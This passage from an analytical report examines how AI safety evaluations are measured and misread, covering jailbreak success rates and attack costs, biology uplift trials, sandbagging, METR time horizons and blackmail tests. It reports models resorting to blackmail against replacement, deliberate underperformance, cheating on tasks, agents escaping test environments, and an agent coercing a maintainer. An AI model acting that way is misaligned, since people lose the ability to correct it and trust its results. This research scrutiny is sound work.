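where x is the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q the real rate. For harassment, the line gave 47.6 cases per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 63.4, and the more realistic simulation had forecast 36.5.

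The correction is fragile because it estimates two unknowns (α and β) from only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, it forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 11.4. It also requires past rates from real use, which testers don't have for a danger that has never occurred.

### Why replays can't find rare catastrophes

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million replies. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million replays is

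1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

The developer would probably find no such failures, yet a service that sent a billion replies a day would produce about a hundred of them daily. Even a million replays without a failure would rule out only rates above about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Testers could replay risky conversations more often than others and then correct for the imbalance. If they sampled them at 100 times the normal rate, they would divide the number of failures found there by 100. This helps only if the old conversations contain the relevant opportunities for a new model to misbehave. If the new model can work for days inside a company's systems and its predecessor couldn't, no old conversation will show what it does with that access. The checks also rely partly on reading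 the model's reasoning, so a model that hid its intentions there might pass. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

### From biology questions to the laboratory

Since nobody can wait for attacks to validate a dangerous-capability evaluation, researchers can give people a model and measure what they achieve with it. Two such studies in biology had very different results.

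Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten participants alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each under one condition. The headline number, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%.

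The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored higher, with 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. So even when all the work is on a screen, a model's own score can overstate or understate how well a novice does with its help.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a physical laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. By then, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology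 experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with no benefit or a modest one, but probably not with the kind of gain that Zhang and colleagues found.

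*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in microscopy, where models' scores on questions about the field did not reliably translate into laboratory competence. The two biology studies used different people, tasks and statistics, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure how well test results carry over to laboratory work. Measuring that properly would require giving the same participants both the questions and the laboratory work.

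Hands-on skill is an obvious explanation for the disappointing laboratory result, and both groups did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 finished the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces too, and their notebooks showed that only 29 people went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%. (Those 29 may also have been better in the laboratory, so others given the right pieces might have done worse.)

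The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial's result may not hold for current models.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such trials. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of this one. The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, about five times the actual figure. Virologists' median was 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%. A single trial can't establish who forecasts best, but this one is a good reason to distrust an expert's rating of how well a biology test will carry over to real use.

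### When a score can bound risk

A test that can't predict the amount of harm may still set an upper limit on it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes how this would work. Testers choose a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into its developer's code each month. They build a task that resembles the harmful one or includes easier parts of it, get the best performance they can from the model, and use the result to estimate a limit on real harm.

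The limit holds only if the test is no harder than the real task, since a model could fail a harder test and still do the real task. The testers must also be at least as capable and well funded as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists. But if anyone can download the model, testers would have to match every researcher who might later improve it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, testers can treat the deployment as fixed for a while and repeat the test as tools and techniques improve.

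Testers also have to rule out underperformance. A model might deliberately do badly, or training might have left it reluctant to do anything harmful. Further training on similar tasks can fix this if the model also underperforms on those tasks. For example, testers might train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others, one of which is colluding with another AI. If the model deliberately does badly only at collusion, the training won't correct it, because the model already does its best on the training tasks. In an undated post, Redwood doubted that models of the time could deceive testers this selectively, but testers need to check this again for each new model.

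If all these conditions hold, a low score is reassuring, but a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out the danger. METR explains that developers used to cite scores below those of human experts as evidence against biological risk, but could no longer make that argument once models outscored the experts on most of the benchmarks.

The laboratory trial doesn't provide a replacement limit. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for advice, so a determined attacker might get more help from a model. But the organizers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

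### An axis or a label?

A report can include transferability as a measure when someone has counted real outcomes. A tester choosing between methods could plot their average errors, 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 for WildChat, against cost. But these numbers describe how well each method did on past models. If a report gives several results for one new model, all from the same method, they will all have the same transferability value, which won't help a reader choose between them.

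For most dangerous capabilities, even that record doesn't exist. METR proposes running trials with human participants about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. One trial with nine successes can't provide an error rate, though regular trials might eventually provide one.

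Until then, a frontier report should state in words, beside each result, whether anyone has checked the test against real use, a live system or a trial with people, and for which models. Scoring this evidence of transfer out of five would let one result dominate another because of a guess.

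## Should safeguard tests report how often protections fail or what it costs to defeat them?

Novices in the biology laboratory trial had access to models with their safety filters off. The public gets models with the filters on, so the danger also depends on how well those protections resist jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates often can't be compared, even when the arithmetic is correct.

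### One model, two rates

Suppose a model gives in to a harmful request 1% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is about 63%. Testers can therefore report either 1% or 63% for the same model, depending on whether they count single tries or count a request as a success if any of 100 tries works.

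Some published comparisons have given one attack many more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The paper scored its own attack on the best of 392 responses to each request, but the older attack on only one. A 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of a set of unaltered harmful requests 50 times, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study had tried 17 attack methods on that model, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges to score responses, but repetition may explain most of such methods' apparent success.

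Readers can't always work out the failure rate after several tries from the rate per try. The 63% figure for 100 tries assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of success on each try. If the model always complied with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, its failure rate would be 1% per try and still 1% after 100 tries. Testers should therefore also publish the rate after several tries or the results for each request.

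The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of participants who eventually succeed. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking models, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Every message counts as an attempt, so a participant who needs twenty messages to get one harmful answer has a success rate of 5%.

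### Harmful by whose standard?

Test sets also differ in how harmful their requests are. Without any attack, models complied with 31 to 52% of one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. That rate is less alarming than it looks because some of the requests were not clearly harmful. One was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found only one clear violation.

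The judge makes mistakes too. If α is the true success rate, then

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Two models that fail equally often can have different measured failure rates if the judge makes different mistakes on their answers. For example, both models might fail half the time, and the judge might be right about 80% of each model's answers. If it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 60%, so the second model looks less safe. Testers can detect this by having people check a sample of answers from each model.

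### Counting the attacker's effort

A success rate also leaves out how hard the attacker had to work. If testers allow ten attempts, a model that complies on the first and a model that complies only on the tenth both score 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the success rate against the computing power used, much as testers do for capabilities, and reports how much computing power it takes to reach a 50% success rate.

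Their results also show why testers need more than one attack. They compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. The training cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but another attack's rate rose from 36% to 67%. Neither version was more resistant to both attacks, which a tester using only one of them would have missed.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, though. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the computation done by the model under attack, so a larger model can look harder to break simply because it uses more computation for each answer.

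### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort needed to defeat protections in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team tested them under identical conditions.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe their toolkit, which combines known jailbreak components into complete attacks. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. They tried these on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To count as a "universal jailbreak" in a domain, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least three quarters of the full set of 72.

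| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts include attacks that were universal in at least one domain. In the cyber domain alone, the average cost for Grok was $24, so the published estimates range from $24 to over $14,000.

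A defender can compare this price with what an attacker might be able to pay. The high bar for success also means that a single lucky answer doesn't count. But the price is itself a headline number, and it depends on several choices.

One choice that affects the reported cost is the formula. The $24 figure is simply the cost per success. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues put the cost at $206 for an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply and then tests those that pass on about a hundred requests, and at $954 for one who skips the screening. All three figures are for the same model in the same domain.

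The attacker's skill matters even more. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal in some domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. An experienced attacker would therefore need to try far fewer candidates, but the published prices are based on random search. They include only what the model's developer charges for each attempt, and leave out the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which someone starting from nothing would have to do first.

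A single price per model also hides differences between domains. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so on that measure Grok did as well as Claude Fable 5. In its own announcement, FAR.AI wrongly said that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". Antipov (2026) went further in an article titled *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for $58"). The $58 is an average over all five domains, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' answers were accurate.

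The ranking of models changed less than the costs when the team varied the screening rules. Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini was always the second cheapest.

The automated judge probably made both of them look safer than they were. In a check against human reviewers, the judge missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the three-quarters threshold. The reviewers found no successes among 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the check can't measure how often the judge misses successes on those models.

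A safeguard report therefore needs both the failure rate and the cost of an attack, ideally as a curve of failure rate against spending for each level of attacker skill. It should also describe what a successful attacker gets. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading each jailbreak on the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

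### With and without safeguards

A cheap jailbreak is much less worrying if the model behind the safeguards has nothing dangerous to offer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to publish both a capability test of a version that refuses nothing and a safeguard test of the protected version. Together the results separate four cases:

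| | Protected version refuses dangerous requests | Protected version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous without safeguards | May be safe to offer online, but the developer must guard the model against theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| Not dangerous without safeguards | Probably safe, even for anyone to download | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |

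They illustrated this with chemistry questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so a report of capability alone would have made them look alike. But GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 complied with only 10 to 15%. The set had only 39 requests, and the conclusion also depends on what level of accuracy is considered too dangerous. If 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, but if 80% is acceptable, both models could be released.

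One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous, nobody needs to test its refusals. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal test shows whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model. Another objection is that creating an unprotected version is dangerous because someone could steal it. That risk is real, but developers already give testers such as AISI models with their safeguards off.

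The safeguard test should also include attacks, because a protected model may refuse every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmark consortium MLCommons, describes a test that scores a system in normal conditions and then under attack. The test uses the same criteria both times, so a change in the judging rules can't explain the difference in scores.

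A single score for a model with its safeguards on may still not be enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, and recommends separate results for each major version that customers can use.

### Protection and wrongful refusals

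A model that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Safeguard reports therefore also need to include the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure how often safeguards block harmless requests. Before trying any jailbreaks, the team sent each model the harmful requests in plain form, and Claude Fable 5's filters blocked all of them before the model could answer. The filters might be precise, or they might block anything resembling chemistry, and a test without harmless requests can't distinguish the two. The same model refused every hacking challenge from Kassianik and colleagues, which suggests that its strong protection may get in the way of some security professionals' work.

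Wrongful refusals can add up quickly because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter will then block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one that arrives.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers both sides. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, then combines the two into a weighted average that favours refusal. This stops a model from winning by refusing everything, but the combined score depends on the weights. Take two invented models:

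| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score if refusal counts for two thirds | Score if refusal counts for four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 99% | 70% | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| Model Y | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 91.0 |

Y ranks higher with one set of weights and X with the other. Neither dominates, so both belong on the Pareto frontier. A hospital laboratory might reasonably choose Y for its staff, while a company running a public chatbot might prefer X. Each needs to see both percentages to choose.

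### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If all n requests are independent and none succeeds, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to a well-known set of 520 harmful requests. Zero failures there means a rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, since a model that failed that often would pass all 520 requests only 0.5% of the time. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could still be far too high for something as serious as help with a biological weapon, and the test is poor evidence against it, because a model with that rate would pass 59% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

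Real test sets are also less informative than their size suggests, because many requests are variations on the same few templates. With ten requests per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 requests give about as much information as 274 independent ones, by Kaur's formula. The problem is worse when a skilled attacker adapts each message to the last answer, because a hundred such messages count as one trial.

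The strength of a clean result also depends on whether the test would have found a problem. Suppose a team of attackers breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks safe models 85% of the time, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same method on a model with a known weakness and reporting how often it succeeds. FAR.AI's results on Grok and Gemini partly serve this purpose, since they show that the toolkit can find weaknesses.

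But the toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with up to about 0.3% of all the attacks working, or some 300,000. The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same kind of calculation. Timm and colleagues assumed the highest success rate statistically compatible with finding nothing, then calculated the cost of a search at that rate. If they had tested twice as many attacks and still found no universal jailbreak, the figure would have roughly doubled, although the safeguards would have been no stronger.

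The team left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. These methods can work better against strong safeguards, so the figure also isn't a minimum price for attackers in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, AISI's Xander Davies said his team had broken every model they had tried to test.

A clean result also applies only to the safeguards in place on the day of the test. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions ended on June 30, with the problem fixed. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so the clean result does not apply to the version that Anthropic first released.

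## How have single numbers misled policy and public debate?

Misreadings like Antipov's "nuclear bomb for $58" headline are easy to find in public debate about AI. Decisions based on them are much harder to identify, partly because officials rarely say which figure persuaded them. METR's time horizon and the 2025 blackmail tests are among the most quoted results in AI safety, and the evidence that they confused people is far better than the evidence that they changed policy. A number affects decisions more directly when a law or a company's own rules make it a threshold, because someone then has to act when a model crosses it.

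### What people read into the time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR extended the trend and predicted that in under a decade AI agents would handle a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

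The chart spread quickly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, it was the main input to AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress that reached millions of people, including the US Vice President. The forecast's reach does not show that it changed government policy, and evidence that any decision depended on the chart is lacking.

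The evidence of confusion is much better. Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx telling a reporter that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Even Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a detailed reference page, mistakes the horizon for working time when it opens by saying that METR measures "how long an AI system can work independently".

People also stretch the result from software to work in general. Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts did this, although METR's paper had not. The error can be large. In a January note, one of the paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software (METR, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

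In the same note, the author warns that a time horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can hand the model every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The estimates are also rough. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

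METR also publishes 80% horizons, but these come from the same curve. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling choices, the curve has two adjustable numbers for each model. One is the 50% horizon, h, and the other is a slope, β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of length t can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

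80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 6 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and a slope of 0.77 gives about one hour. A model that improves only at very long tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon than before, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

Even so, the second figure can change the ranking. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours for 50% success, which makes Opus look almost twice as capable. For 80% success, Gemini leads with 90 minutes to Opus's 70. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither order is certain, but a reader who saw only the 50% figures would not know that.

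### How much of the criticism holds up?

Witkin mainly criticizes the human side of the comparison. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart's range, METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. It found the engineers who attempted the tasks mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired ones. Witkin also points out that in the original results no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which are closer to real work. He concludes that nothing substantive can be learned from the chart.

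METR accepts part of this criticism. It says its 2-hour tasks are best thought of as tasks a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours, so a claim about what takes "humans" 2 hours is too broad. But it maintains that the trend is sound, because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000 and errors in the human times are small by comparison.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested that defence by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%, whereas Witkin thinks they are already too high. The doubling time could also be wrong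 if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

So Witkin seems right to distrust the hours but wrong to dismiss the trend, although the trend is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling on the chart can hide very uneven progress. *How to game the METR plot* recovers the same kind of trend from each model's overall accuracy, using the distribution of task lengths and one fixed slope. On that view, the chart mostly converts accuracy into the hours that caught the public's attention.

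By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures with the scoring rule for each, and said that none was a robust measurement.

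That is close to what a frontier report should do, even though the three figures don't trade off against each other and a Pareto chart of them would be useless. A frontier report would have put the success rate, the messier tasks and the budget next to the headline number (a larger budget can make a horizon several times longer). It would not have fixed the small sample of engineers or the shortage of long tasks. Fithian proposes publishing horizons with plots that let readers check how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

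Two headlines offer slight evidence that a second result can change the coverage. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements by adding longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and its full title adds that models "lag on judgment". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, also put the failure on judgement in the headline. He left out how often the models finish that week's work, but each headline gave readers two results instead of one.

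### Blackmail in 96% of runs

The blackmail result first appeared in May 2025, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Willison quotes the finding that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

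PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without describing the scenario. A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

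The researchers had designed the scenario to produce this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told a journalist in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model emailed the chief executive instead, the team would add a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. They kept removing alternatives until the harmful option looked like the best one, although a model could always accept being replaced. Anthropic said openly that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and Nolan's article quotes this below the headline.

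The 96% is therefore a rate within one extreme situation, and what it means for real use depends on how often that situation arises. If it arose in one working session in ten million, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail attempt per ten million sessions, and a 79% rate would mean roughly the same. How often the situation arises matters far more than the differences between models, but the test didn't measure it.

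The result soon came up in Congress, when Representative Neal Dunn raised it with Jack Clark of Anthropic at a June hearing on AI and China (US Congress, 2025). Dunn stressed that it was an experiment, then asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and suggested that Congress study Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt much better. Neither man mentioned a percentage or the alternatives that the researchers had removed. The exchange shows that the test was used in an argument, but not that it changed a law.

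Anthropic had just put Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, the first model to reach it, and added safety measures. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explains that the rating was largely about whether the model could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons, though the article's title might suggest that it followed from the blackmail result. The clearest response to the blackmail tests came from Anthropic itself. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company changed its training data and methods, and that the behaviour improved in later releases.

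### Apes, desserts and the AI Security Institute

In July 2025 researchers at AISI criticised the blackmail study and others like it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares tests for "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. When one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted every sign, he found that the trainers had been prompting the animals without realising it.

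Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI studies: reliance on anecdote, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so they think it shows what a model can do but is weak evidence of what it tends to do. They suggest testing whether the menacing story matters. For example, a tester could tell a model to recommend dessert A but also tell it that dessert B is better. If its choice of dessert varies as much as its choice between obeying a shutdown order and finishing its work, the shutdown result may only show how models handle conflicting instructions.

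David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the paper by Summerfield and colleagues showed that these evaluations rest on a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines". They had written that scheming might be a real danger and deserved better research for that reason, so Sacks had simplified their argument much as the press had simplified Anthropic's.

Anthropic's researchers defended the study. Lynch said he wanted to educate people about the risk and that a shocking demonstration was the best way to do so. His colleague Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had stated very prominently that the study's purpose was stress-testing, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame for misreadings. Sören Mindermann, a co-author, noted that the criticisms apply to some scheming studies more than others, which Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge.

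Hubinger has a point, which is awkward for frontier reports, since Anthropic published the conditions and many people ignored them. A second rate might have been harder to ignore. If Anthropic had also run the scenario with the chief executive reachable, and again with an ordinary complaints procedure, it could have reported a range of rates from the open version to the closed one. A journalist can fit a range into a headline more easily than a description of the setup. Reporting a range would also have partly followed Summerfield and colleagues' recommendation to state how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

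Dismissing the test altogether would also have been a mistake. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that an agent has tried to coerce someone in the real world, not just in a laboratory.

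Lawmakers have reacted more strongly to incidents than to scores. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats wrote to both companies the next month, demanded explanations and called for hearings. A year earlier, Dunn had asked the panel a question and ended by thanking them.

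### A $100 test and a $10 million attacker

Under developers' safety policies, a test result is supposed to lead directly to a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies in 2025. Typically, a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and must add protections or hold the model back if the result crosses a threshold.

Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, thinks AI safety evaluations are "broken". In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) says that developers typically run them on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on running a model, more than 100,000 times as much. He adds that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive test could also give early warning of what ordinary users will soon be able to do.

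The $100 and $10 million figures aren't quite comparable if the first pays for one attempt and the second for a whole campaign, but repeated attempts strengthen his point. If a model fails a task in all five of its $100 runs, its chance of success per run could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with $10 million could buy 100,000 runs. If the runs were independent and the target allowed that many tries, even a 1 in 10,000 chance per run would produce about ten successes.

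The effect of spending the money on one very long run is harder to assess. Brown points out that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month, and by then its developer may have a newer model. He therefore wants testers to measure success at several budgets and extrapolate the curve to larger ones. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, because some curves flatten and nobody knows in advance where.

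AI companies recognise the problem in principle. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic asked for enough testing resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. In its own policy, OpenAI asked testers to approximate the full capability that the expected adversary could draw out of the model. Neither company specified a budget, so an outsider who read that a model stayed below a threshold couldn't tell whether the assumed attacker had $100 or $10 million.

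Brown warns of a possible error. Documenting an actual one would require re-running a cleared model at a far larger budget and finding that it exceeds the risk threshold. Of all these cases, this is where a frontier report would help most, because the missing information is how success changes with budget. Executives deciding on a release could see whether success was still rising when the testers stopped, and then ask what their most worrying attacker could afford.

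### Training compute as a legal line

Lawmakers need a number that is available before anyone has tested the model, so that developers know whether the law applies to them. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

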